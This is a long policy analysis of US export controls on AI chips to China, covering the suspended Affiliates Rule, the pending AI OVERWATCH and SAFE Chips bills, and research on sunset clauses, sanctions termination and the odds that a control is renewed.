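The terms of the exchange look fairly good for the United States, which paused a rule that had been in force for six weeks, while China paused controls that could have disrupted chip, car and weapons production worldwide. What China delivered is harder to judge. UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* (2026) repeats an unnamed think tank's finding that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States fell by 75 per cent in the year after Busan. This is weak evidence without the underlying data, but it fits the American complaints, and exports can fall even under a suspension if the government approves licences slowly.

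The case against the suspension starts with BIS's conclusion in September 2025 that the old approach was "not sufficient to adequately protect" American security, and that security required the Affiliates Rule or a stricter one. Six weeks later, BIS went back to the old approach without explaining why the danger had become acceptable. Other governments may conclude that American security rules are negotiable. China could also conclude that it should answer the next American restriction with a new export control, since the last one worked. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, says that China's export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

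By 10 January, the suspension will also have given listed companies 14 months to prepare by selling stakes down to 49 per cent, moving business to companies they control but do not own, or stockpiling goods through subsidiaries. No public evidence shows how many have done so. But BIS created the rule because it believed listed companies were already restructuring to avoid controls, so there is little reason to assume they have stopped. Reinstating the rule would not recover goods that subsidiaries bought during the suspension.

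Exporters may prepare less seriously each time BIS moves the date, much as rural carriers came to expect more time with Huawei equipment. But a former BIS official said major companies were already updating contracts for January, according to the National Law Review, which is some evidence against this. Law firms that sell compliance advice do have an interest in repeating such remarks.

The suspension seems to have kept the rule useful as a bargaining tool while weakening the security argument for it. An official defending the rule's return as a security measure would now have to explain why it was unnecessary for 14 months. BIS could partly repair the argument by publishing what it learned during the suspension, or by restoring the rule for Russia while keeping it suspended for China.

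### Developments since November

Both sides have added pressure during the truce. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department announced its rule on AI chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. On 24 November, three days before the deadline, it nevertheless extended the pause on the gallium ban. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 per cent rate for China. China asked the United States to return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond.

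This pattern suggests that both governments treat the suspensions as separate from their other disputes, at least while talks continue. Chinese subsidiaries can still buy goods that the Affiliates Rule would restrict, but the November rule reduces what China gains from the truce by limiting their access to rented chips, even if BIS never brings the Affiliates Rule back.

The two governments are negotiating another extension. Because 10 January 2027 is a Sunday, when the Federal Register is not published, BIS would normally need to publish an extension by Friday 8 January. If it does not, the Affiliates Rule returns, and China's October 2025 controls return at about the same time unless China acts. The gallium ban would stay suspended until 27 January, leaving China 17 days to decide whether to let the ban return.

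## Bills in Congress that would restrict AI chips for a fixed period

Congress is close to banning sales of the most powerful AI chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban is part of the annual US defence bill, the NDAA, and comes from the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of several recent bills that combine chip restrictions with time limits. Most of these limits would end only the period in which officials may not change which chips a ban covers. The ban itself would continue after that date unless officials narrowed it.

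### The H200 rule and the licences issued under it

The dispute is about Nvidia's H200 chip, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. BIS wrote the policy into its rules in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imported AI chips that are not for the US technology supply chain, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The tariff gives the government a share of the money from chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

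BIS used its new freedom to approve nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Tencent and Alibaba are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. But BIS can make changes this large without asking Congress, and the bills would take away some of that power.

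### What the bills would ban

Three senators from each party introduced the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 4 December 2025. It would require a licence to send advanced data-centre chips to China and other listed adversaries, or to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there, and the Commerce Secretary would have to refuse every application. The ban would cover the H200 and all more powerful chips.

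Two weeks later Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would ban the same kinds of chips at first but later let BIS license them, and Congress could block each licence. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

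The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced with four colleagues in April 2026, divides chips into two groups. BIS could eventually license "covered" chips such as the H200, but it would have to refuse all licences for stronger "restricted" chips.

| | SAFE Chips Act | House AI OVERWATCH Act | Senate AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
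| H200-class chips | Ban with no end date | Ban until 14 days after a strategy reaches Congress | Ban until 14 days after a strategy reaches Congress |
| Blackwell chips and stronger | Ban with no end date | Same as the H200 | Ban with no end date |
| When officials may change the thresholds | 30 months after enactment | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |
| What they need for a change | A committee vote and a briefing to Congress | A committee vote | A committee vote, consultation with Congress, an updated strategy and no harm to national security |
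| Congress's role in each licence | None, because BIS issues no licences | 30 days to pass a joint resolution | 30 days' notice |
| Existing licences | No provision | Ended at once | Ended at once |

The bills differ on chips that BIS has already approved. Either version of AI OVERWATCH would cancel the licences for those chips on the day it became law. The SAFE Chips Act would require officials to refuse applications but has no clause on licences they have already granted, so Nvidia could argue that those remained valid.

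The bills also differ over weaker chips. All three cover chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and some smaller chips with high performance density. They also cover chips with high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from memory. The SAFE Chips Act sets that threshold at 4,100 gigabytes per second, and both AI OVERWATCH bills set it at 1,400. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China with a bandwidth of about 4,000, so it appears to be covered by both AI OVERWATCH bills but to narrowly avoid the SAFE Chips Act.

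The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act defines restricted chips partly by age. It restricts chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, as in the January rule, but lowers the limit to 4,800 for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. A new data-centre chip with a performance of 5,000 would therefore be banned outright, while BIS could license an H200, which is more than three times as powerful. This would stop Nvidia from designing another slower chip for China, as it has done several times.

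Both AI OVERWATCH bills would also loosen one set of rules by letting American companies that meet security standards send covered chips to many other countries without a licence. The companies would have to keep ownership and control of the chips, and keep at least half of their own computing power in the United States. This exemption has no expiry date.

Another House bill, the RESTRICT Act (H.R. 6879), would reportedly expire five years after becoming law. If so, it has a sunset clause in the strict sense, unlike the other three bills.

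### The end of a ban and the end of a lock

The ban in the SAFE Chips Act has no end date. The bill's 30-month period applies only to the technical limits that define an advanced chip, which officials may not change during that time.

Suppose a company applied to sell H200s to a Shanghai data centre on the day after the lock ended. BIS would still have to refuse. To approve the sale, officials would first have to redefine the chip:

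1. The End-User Review Committee, which also decides on the Entity List, would approve new limits by majority vote.
2. The Commerce Secretary would brief two congressional committees at least 30 days before publishing the change. The briefing would have to explain why the change was in the national interest and how it would affect Chinese AI companies and China's military.
3. The Secretary would publish the new limits.
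4. BIS might also have to reclassify the H200, because the bill separately covers anything listed under ECCN 3A090.

The committee must vote unanimously to remove a company from the Entity List, but a majority could loosen the chip limits for all of China. All its members work for the president, so requiring a vote could stop one department from loosening the limits alone but probably wouldn't stop a president determined to loosen them.

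The bill would stop BIS from loosening the ban during the fixed period by raising the threshold in its own control list or changing the formula for total processing performance. It writes the threshold into the statute and fixes the formula as it stood the day before enactment. BIS could probably still tighten the ban during that period by adding chips to 3A090.

The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act applies its 24-month lock to both restricted and covered chips. The ban on restricted chips has no end date, but officials could shrink it after the lock by raising the limit of 21,000. A Blackwell chip that fell below the new limit would become a covered chip, which BIS could license. Officials would have to find that the change would not harm national security, but ECRA rules out most court review of such decisions.

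If nobody acted when either lock ended, the ban would continue with the old thresholds, whereas an expiring ban would lapse.

### A temporary ban that depends on a report

AI OVERWATCH contains one ban with an end condition. Both the House and Senate versions would make BIS refuse all licences for covered chips until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress a strategy, which the Senate version calls the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. Neither version sets a deadline for the strategy, so the ban could last a few weeks or continue indefinitely.

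The Commerce Secretary would therefore decide when the ban ended. An administration that wanted to sell chips could submit the report quickly, and one that opposed sales could leave it unfinished. The 2010 sanctions act on Iran has a similar clause, but it takes effect when the president certifies that Iran has changed its conduct, which is much harder to achieve than submitting a report.

The Senate version would make it harder to write the report quickly, because the strategy would have to assess China's production of comparable chips for fiscal years 2026 and 2027. The House version would require only 2026. The US fiscal year 2027 ends on 30 September 2027. Officials could use a forecast, but if they waited for the full year's figures, the ban on H200s would last until at least mid-October 2027.

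Officials would also have to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. Supporters of exports often argue that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while opponents think China will build its own industry anyway and use imports to catch up in the meantime. The end of the ban would not depend on the officials' answer, because their strategy would start the 14 days even if they concluded that exports were dangerous.

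#### From the end of the ban to a licence

The end of the temporary ban would not restore the January 2026 rule in full. If the strategy reached Congress on 1 March 2027, the process under the Senate version would run as follows:

1. BIS refuses any application it receives before 15 March, within one business day.
2. On 15 March an exporter applies to sell H200s to a Chinese company.
3. BIS sends two congressional committees the application, the proposed licence and a set of certifications, with the analysis behind them.
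4. BIS can issue the licence 30 days after the committees receive these documents, so mid-April is the earliest possible date. The wait is 60 days for documents sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away.

BIS would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer has supported, or will support, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. That would be hard to say of Tencent or Alibaba while both are on the Pentagon's list. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for Americans, weaken the US lead in installed computing power or harm national security.

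These duties would continue after the temporary ban ended. They resemble the reporting requirements for foreign policy controls in the 1979 Export Administration Act, but under that act the president had to justify keeping a control, while BIS would have to justify each exception under the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### What the 18 months cover

In July 2026 the AI OVERWATCH Act became part of the Senate's version of the NDAA. *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that this version cut a ban on chips like Nvidia's Blackwells from two years to 18 months. But in the bill Banks introduced in April, the ban on those chips had no end date, and the only two-year period was the lock on thresholds.

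The report could mean that senators shortened the lock on the definition of a restricted chip, so the ban would continue after 18 months unless officials changed that definition. Or it could mean that they gave the ban itself an expiry date, so it would end unless Congress renewed it.

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, supports the second reading. It describes the measure as affirming Trump's prohibition on the most advanced chips and extending it "for 18 months". It lists the certifications separately, as a condition for licensing less advanced chips, so the 18 months do not seem to apply to the H200.

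Later accounts make a shorter lock on the bill's thresholds somewhat more likely, though the wording from the sponsor's own office is a good reason for doubt. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Two days later Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, described a ban of "at least 18 months". Both descriptions would fit a ban with no end date whose thresholds officials could change after 18 months. As of 5 December, negotiators had not published the final text, which would settle the matter.

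Even a true expiry would not make Blackwell sales legal without a licence. BIS's own rules require one, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to chips above the H200's class, so it would probably refuse an application the day after the ban ended, as it would today. But BIS could then change that policy with a rule that took effect immediately. The expiry would return the decision to BIS, much as the end of the No Technology for Terror Act in 2031 would for foreign-made items going to Iran.

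### Which dates fall before January 2029

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so the next president would decide what follows any restriction that lasts beyond that date. In the table, each measure is assumed to become law at the end of December 2026.

| Time limit | Strategy arrives on 31 March 2027 | Strategy arrives on 1 October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on H200-class chips | April 2027 | October 2027 |
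| 18-month ban or lock, counted from enactment | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| 18-month lock, counted from the strategy | September 2028 | April 2029 |
| 24-month lock, counted from the strategy | March 2029 | October 2029 |
| SAFE Chips Act's 30-month lock | June 2029 | June 2029 |
| RESTRICT Act's reported five years | December 2031 | December 2031 |

With a 24-month lock, the Commerce Department would have to submit the strategy by 20 January 2027 for Trump's officials to have any chance of changing the thresholds. That would leave the department only three weeks to write it. With an 18-month lock, the department would have until 20 July 2027. Shortening the lock by six months could therefore decide which president can loosen the ban.

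If the 18 months run from enactment instead, they end in June 2028 whatever the Commerce Department does. Trump would still have almost seven months left in office. Congress would have to debate any extension during a presidential election campaign, and Trump could veto it.

### Who can block a sale, a change or an extension

The House version of AI OVERWATCH uses a procedure from American arms sales. BIS would notify Congress of a proposed licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can block this kind of executive decision only by making law, so the resolution would have to go to the president. A president whose own officials had proposed the licence would probably veto it.

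Congress would then need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override the veto. If every member voted, that would be 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the Congress that meets in January. If all the Democrats voted to override, they would need at most 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

The 30-day limit makes blocking a licence even harder. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. Congress would therefore have to pass the resolution within about two and a half weeks, then override the veto almost immediately. If Congress missed the deadline, BIS could issue the licence. In 2019 both houses voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

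Later drafts of the bill gave Congress less power over individual licences. The original House bill had a fast-track procedure that would have kept opponents in the Senate from delaying a vote on a joint resolution. Mast's June version for the House defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the joint resolution but dropped the fast track. The Senate bill has no joint resolution. Its absence probably matters less than it seems, because Congress would rarely have won such a vote. The written certifications may restrain officials more, since members could use them in hearings and budget negotiations.

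The same arithmetic applies to other decisions:

| Decision | Who can make it | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| License an H200 sale after the temporary ban | BIS, with certifications | A new law, probably over a veto |
| Loosen the thresholds during a lock | Congress, by a new law | Either house, or a veto |
| Loosen the thresholds after a lock | Officials, with a committee majority | A new law, probably over a veto |
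| Extend a ban that is about to expire | Congress, by a new law | Either house, or a veto |

While a ban or lock is in force, members of Congress who want to keep it can refuse to pass any bill that would end it. Once a lock ends, a president who wants sales can veto bills that would reverse what officials do. An expiring ban helps such a president even more, because the president only has to stop Congress from extending it. Congress renewed sanctions on Iran by majorities large enough to override a veto, but support for chip controls has not faced a similar test. Members who vote for a restriction in committee may not vote to override a president of their own party.

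Congress could put an extension in a later NDAA, so that a president would have to veto the whole defence bill to stop it. That would make a veto politically riskier, but still possible. Trump vetoed the defence bill for 2021, and Congress overrode him.

### The supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s

Congress has slowed the loosening of computing controls before. The defence bill for 1998 made officials wait 180 days before raising the performance threshold for computer exports to certain countries, including China. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. Officials still raised the threshold several times by January 2002. The wait gave Congress time to stop each increase, but it passed no law to do so.

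Ordinary computers were improving so quickly that a threshold soon covered machines that companies sold in large numbers. Delay then became hard to defend, even for members of Congress who worried about China. A fixed threshold for AI chips could run into the same problem. The 4,800 threshold is already well below the performance of the H200, and by 2029 it will probably be an even smaller share of what a new data-centre chip can do.

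The current bills improve on the 1998 law in one respect, because a lock forbids changes entirely until it ends, while a waiting period only delays them. The case for holding a threshold steady may also be stronger now. A buyer can combine many older AI chips to train a large model, so a chip can remain valuable to China long after American companies have moved on to a better one. But once a lock ends, the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act relies on much the same method as the 1998 law, requiring a report to Congress and a wait, this time of 30 days.

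### The negotiations over the defence bill

Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips before they went to China. It passed the Senate in 2025 as part of that year's NDAA, but a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House removed it from the final bill. According to Banks's office, the administration then adopted the bill's main principles in its January rule. The rule requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, but BIS can drop that condition at any time.

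The House passed its NDAA without chip provisions comparable to those in the 2026 bills. In July, senior senators included AI OVERWATCH in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which aims to stop allies from selling chipmaking equipment to China. But Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The administration had not taken a public position on the chip measures.

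Both Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who expects to replace him in January, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

#### Arguments for and against the ban

The sponsors present AI OVERWATCH as supporting the president. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and Banks says the bill reinforces that policy. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy group that also backed the Iran sanctions bill, argues that American companies should not have to queue behind Chinese customers for scarce chips. Unlike the security argument, this supply argument would lose force if Nvidia became able to meet demand before the ban ended.

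The ban would matter even if Trump already opposes Blackwell sales, because a president can abandon a policy in a day, as the H200 decision showed. It would also keep Blackwell chips out of the trade talks with China while it lasted. This may be its most important effect, since the suspension of the Affiliates Rule shows that the administration is willing to exchange export restrictions for Chinese concessions. A fixed end date would weaken this effect, because Chinese negotiators could wait until 2028 and ask for the chips then.

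The White House has tried to shape the AI OVERWATCH bill without endorsing it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions about Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. BIS restricted such access by rule in November. If Congress enacted similar provisions, a later BIS could not remove all of those restrictions on its own.

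Opponents have focused on the harm to American industry. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged members to pass the defence bill without additions that would hurt AI chip companies. Nvidia and others in an industry group had also said that tracking exported chips was untested and might not be technically possible. That objection became harder to defend when Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software.

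The immediate cost of a Blackwell ban looks small, since Nvidia cannot sell those chips to China now and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The longer-term cost is harder to estimate. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, and some similar sales could need a licence and a certification to Congress if the final text keeps AI OVERWATCH's low limit on memory bandwidth.

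#### The position in early December

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three chip bills in the final NDAA. Eastland reports that Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed and that the bills had changed little. AI OVERWATCH thus survived the stage at which Nvidia had defeated GAIN AI the year before. Scott then opened a hearing at which senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls.

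Both houses still have to pass the package, and then either Trump must sign it or Congress must override his veto. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If it failed to pass this one before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the chip bills would lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The January 2026 rule would meanwhile stay in force, and BIS could keep issuing H200 licences.

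## What research says about expiry dates, renewal and signals

Legal scholars were debating expiry dates long before Congress considered them for AI chip bans. Some think a deadline makes lawmakers learn from experience, while others think it mainly creates recurring work for lobbyists. Political scientists have collected data on almost 400 sets of sanctions, including whether and how they ended. None of these studies covers AI chips, and many concern taxes or sanctions on small countries, so applying their results to chip controls requires some care.

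### Temporary laws as a way to learn

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) treats temporary laws as a way to act under uncertainty. Lawmakers who face a new danger can pass a law on the evidence they have, watch what happens, and decide again at the expiry date. If the law turns out badly, it ends without a repeal.

Expiry dates also shift power from the president to Congress. Once Congress has given a president permanent powers, it usually needs a veto-proof majority to take them back. A president with temporary powers has to ask Congress to extend them. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes a similar effect in American states, where legislatures can influence a board or agency by threatening to let it expire.

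In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses rarely give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and recommends a presumption against temporary laws. The Export Administration Act fits that view well, since Congress often just moved its expiry date.

But presidents could fall back on emergency powers, so the Act's expiry date was never much of a threat. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, state sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Laws that put an expiry date on whole agencies brought the most consistent gains, although these varied a lot between states. Laws that put one on individual rules helped only if legislators actually reviewed the rules and a rule ended unless they acted. The geospatial AI control would have ended if BIS had not acted, but legislators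 did not review it. BIS renewed it twice without involving Congress or publishing any evidence about the software.

### Lobbying at every deadline

Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, describes how American lawmakers put expiry dates on tax breaks to get around budget rules, while expecting the breaks to become permanent. Companies then cannot be sure of renewal, and lawmakers can extract "rents" from lobbyists, meaning benefits that lawmakers receive only because they could refuse to renew the breaks. Shorter terms give lawmakers more opportunities to do this.

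The budget motive hardly applies to export controls, which cost the government little. The lobbying problem does apply, but who has to lobby depends on what happens if nobody acts. SK Hynix's annual licence resembles an expiring tax break, because the company loses its permission unless officials renew it. It therefore has a strong reason to offer them something, such as a factory in New York. If a ban on Blackwell chips were due to expire, Nvidia would gain from inaction and would only have to persuade one house of Congress, or the president, to block an extension.

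Permanent rules attract lobbying too. Nvidia spent months persuading the Trump administration to allow H200 sales, although no deadline forced officials to reconsider. This is probably the best answer to Viswanathan and Kysar. An expiry date may affect the timing of lobbying more than the amount, although a company that must ask again every year seems likely to spend more over time.

### Rules for technology that regulators cannot predict

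Ranchordás (2015) defends temporary rules for new products whose development regulators cannot predict. Regulators can test such rules and review them on a schedule. They can also use a "sunrise clause", which sets a rule in advance but delays its start to give companies time to adjust. In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (2016), Ranchordás applies similar reasoning to online platforms that compete with hotels and taxis.

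Officials face the same prediction problem with AI chips. A performance threshold that covers only the best chips when officials set it may cover ordinary ones a few years later, as happened with computers in the 1990s.

A city that lets a rule on holiday rentals lapse too early can pass it again and lose fairly little, but a government cannot recall chips once a company has shipped them. The case for letting a control end automatically is therefore much weaker when officials are unsure how dangerous a chip is, and not just how best to regulate it. They could still use an expiry date if the chip then required a licence by default, instead of becoming free to sell.

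Temporary controls can also have permanent effects. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, suggest that governments can use a temporary law as a "nudge", because people may keep the habits they form under it. For export controls, such lasting habits can be a drawback. A Chinese cloud company that spends two years adapting its software to Chinese chips may not return to Nvidia when a ban ends, even if the ban failed.

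### Why a mild default can prevent renewal

Oh (2015) argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law's chance of renewal depends on the underlying permanent policy, not on the temporary law itself. The argument uses the concept of a "gridlock zone", a range of policies that nobody can change because some player with a veto prefers each of them to any proposed alternative.

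Suppose 0 stands for unrestricted chip sales and 10 for a total ban. Two players must agree to any new law. One wants a result as close as possible to 4, and the other as close as possible to 7. A temporary law set at 7 is about to expire.

- If the default is 0, the first player would be four points from the preferred policy after a lapse but only three points away under the ban. Both players support renewal.
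- If the default is 5, the first player would be only one point away after a lapse. That player refuses to renew, and the ban ends.

Neither player has changed position. The ban ends in the second case because the default is more tolerable to the player who wanted less.

This helps explain the 17-year deadlock over the Export Administration Act, since many members of Congress could accept regulations under emergency powers. It also suggests a problem with a temporary statutory ban on Blackwell chips. After it expired, BIS would still require a licence and presume refusal, so members who wanted only moderate controls would have little reason to extend the ban. They would be under more pressure if expiry allowed the chips to be sold freely, but a failed extension would then do far more damage.

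Congress kept extending the Iran Sanctions Act even though a lapse would have changed little. This is consistent with the model, which predicts trouble only when someone with a veto prefers the default, since nearly every member wanted firm sanctions on Iran.

### What the data show about how sanctions end

Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel, of the GIGA research institute in Hamburg, built the International Sanctions Termination dataset. It covers sanctions by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations from 1990 to 2018, including those already in force in 1990. *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Grauvogel, Attia and Valencia, 2024) defines sanctions as government-led restrictions that promote political objectives towards another country, its leadership or entities directly associated with it. Each case pairs one sender with one target, so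 American and European sanctions on the same country count separately.

The researchers worked mainly from the official documents that imposed, extended, changed and removed the sanctions. As Attia and Grauvogel (2021) explain, they recorded three features of a measure's design:

- an expiry date
- a review provision, which makes officials reconsider the measure regularly
- termination requirements, which set out what the target must do to get the sanctions lifted

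In *Easier In Than Out* (2019), based on an early version of the data, Attia and Grauvogel reported large differences between senders.

| Sender | Cases | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 | 8 years |
| United Nations | 32 | 7 years |
| European Union | 75 | 6 years |
| Regional organisations | About 35 | 5 years |

Only 5 per cent of American decisions had an expiry date, and around 10 per cent had a review provision. More than a third of the American documents did not state clear objectives. Most UN cases had both a review provision and clear requirements for relief.

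Attia and Grauvogel think that expiry dates and reviews make sanctions less likely to be forgotten. Their example is the European arms embargo on China, which dates from 1989 and has neither. It formally remains in place but has practically no effect on European arms sales. Portela (2025) credits sunset clauses with making UN sanctions easier to end, but notes that senders often leave some residual measure in place after the crisis ends.

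Most sanctions end. In the early version of the data, senders had lifted about 85 per cent of 292 cases by 2018. According to GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions*, the figure was just over 74 per cent in the later version, which has almost 400 cases. The number of American cases rose from 150 to 245. Three more years of data can't easily account for that increase, so the researchers probably also changed how they counted.

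Fewer than a third of sanctions cases ended with the target doing everything the sender wanted, so senders often had to choose between keeping sanctions that had not worked and giving up. In *The termination of international sanctions*, Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest examined separately when targets complied and when senders gave up. They found that targets with weak economies and unstable politics were more likely to comply. Senders were more likely to give up after a change of leadership or when politically aligned with the target. In 2009, for example, Barack Obama lifted sanctions that George W. Bush had imposed more than six years earlier on 44 countries that had refused to exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court.

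In more than 43 per cent of the early cases, senders lifted their sanctions step by step. When several senders had sanctioned the same country, they lifted their sanctions in the same year less than a third of the time. A buyer might therefore get less relief than it expected when one government's chip controls expire.

#### Why the data cannot isolate the effect of an expiry date

Governments are more likely to set an expiry date when they expect a short crisis, or when a reluctant partner will not agree to anything longer. Such measures might end early even without a date. Many European sanctions, for instance, respond to coups and end once civilians return to power. The table therefore does not show that leaving out an expiry date makes a measure last longer.

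In a thesis on the 245 American cases, Hedman tested whether expiry dates make sanctions less successful, as bargaining theory might predict, and found no statistically significant effect. But if the 5 per cent figure holds for the larger dataset, only about a dozen American cases had an expiry date, too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Clear termination requirements did increase the chance of success, especially for new sanctions.

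The American share also depends on what counts as an expiry date. Many American sanctions depend on national emergencies, which end after a year unless the president renews them. If the researchers had counted that as an expiry date, the share would presumably be far above 5 per cent. The data may therefore group sanctions that depend on yearly renewal with permanent ones.

Grauvogel and Attia (2020), in *How Do International Sanctions End?*, object more broadly that earlier statistical researchers usually treated the end of sanctions as a single event and the sender's costs as mainly economic. Treating the end as a single event leaves out sanctions that officials stop applying without formally lifting, and sanctions that return. The chip rules would be hard to code for the same reason, since BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review without ending any control.

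### How long a renewable control can last

Suppose officials must renew a control every six months and have the same chance of success, *p*, each time. The control certainly lasts for one term. It reaches a second term with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of terms:

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 95 per cent, the answer is 1 / 0.05 = 20 terms, or 10 years. At 80 per cent it is five terms, or two and a half years.

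| Chance of renewal at each deadline | Average life | Chance of lasting more than five years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 years | 11% |
| 90% | 5 years | 35% |
| 95% | 10 years | 60% |
| 99% | 50 years | 90% |

The averages are higher than the typical result because a few controls last a very long time. With a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time, half of all controls would end within seven years. Small differences in that chance affect the average most when renewal is very likely, which is also when they are hardest to estimate. The European Union renewed its economic sanctions on Russia more than 20 times without a lapse. If the chance of renewal had been 80 per cent each time, the probability of 20 renewals in a row would have been about 1 per cent. It would have been 36 per cent with a 95 per cent chance and 82 per cent with a 99 per cent chance. The record therefore makes 80 per cent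 very implausible but is weak evidence for choosing between 95 and 99 per cent.

US national emergencies allow a rough comparison. CEPR, a think tank, cites a Congressional Research Service count of 77 emergencies declared under IEEPA by September 2025, lasting more than nine years on average. With yearly renewal, a nine-year average implies about an 89 per cent chance of renewal each year. The real chance is probably higher, because many of these emergencies are still in effect and will raise the average.

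#### What longer terms change

Moving from six-month to one-year terms doubles a control's average life from 10 to 20 years if the chance of renewal stays at 95 per cent. But that chance may fall if the danger comes from political change, because a one-year term leaves twice as much time for it. A control with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each half-year would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the whole year, so the longer term would hardly change its average life.

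Longer terms therefore help most when the danger is that a government will use the deadline to threaten a lapse. That was a large part of the European problem, so the twelve-month term adopted in June 2026 may well reduce the risk as well as postpone it.

#### Elections and bargaining

The chance of renewal can also vary while its average stays the same. Suppose a country holds an election every four years, with eight renewals in each cycle. The chance is 99 per cent at seven of them but 67 per cent at the one just after the election. The average is still 95 per cent.

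A control that starts just after that risky renewal lasts about 10.3 years on average, compared with about 7.4 years for one that starts just before it. In the first case, the control has only about a 7 per cent chance of lapsing before the next election, but a 31 per cent chance of ending at the first renewal after that election. A company would learn little from the average and should watch that one deadline most closely.

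Bargaining also complicates the calculation. A government that delays renewal, as Hungary did in January 2025, often wants a concession rather than a lapse. Renewal may then be almost certain, but the other governments may have to concede more to get it. The control could still lapse if they misjudge, for example by offering too little or too late. If that happened at one in 50 deadlines, a control with six-month terms would still last 25 years on average, but the other governments might have made dozens of concessions by then.

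### What a renewal tells the target

The country under sanctions has to decide whether to concede or wait. If the sanctions cost it $1 billion a term and have a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time, it can expect to lose $20 billion by waiting. At 80 per cent, the expected loss is only $5 billion. If conceding to the sender's demands would cost it $10 billion, it should concede at 95 per cent and wait at 80 per cent. The sender therefore wants to look determined whether it is or not, so the target has good reason to distrust statements alone.

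Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make such a message believable. They can "sink costs" by paying for something in advance, such as moving troops. They can also "tie their hands" by creating audience costs, the political damage they would suffer at home for backing down. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds costs that a government incurs in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, each of the four could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs could do so even when the cost was low.

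Renewing an export control can be costly in several of these ways:

1. The sender's own companies keep losing sales, much like a cost paid in instalments. A government that renews despite large losses probably cares about the control.
2. An early renewal gives up the chance to trade the control for something in the final weeks. An undecided government would be more likely to wait.
3. A unanimous renewal needs the consent of the most reluctant government. The target learns that even this government preferred renewal to a lapse, although perhaps only after receiving something in return.

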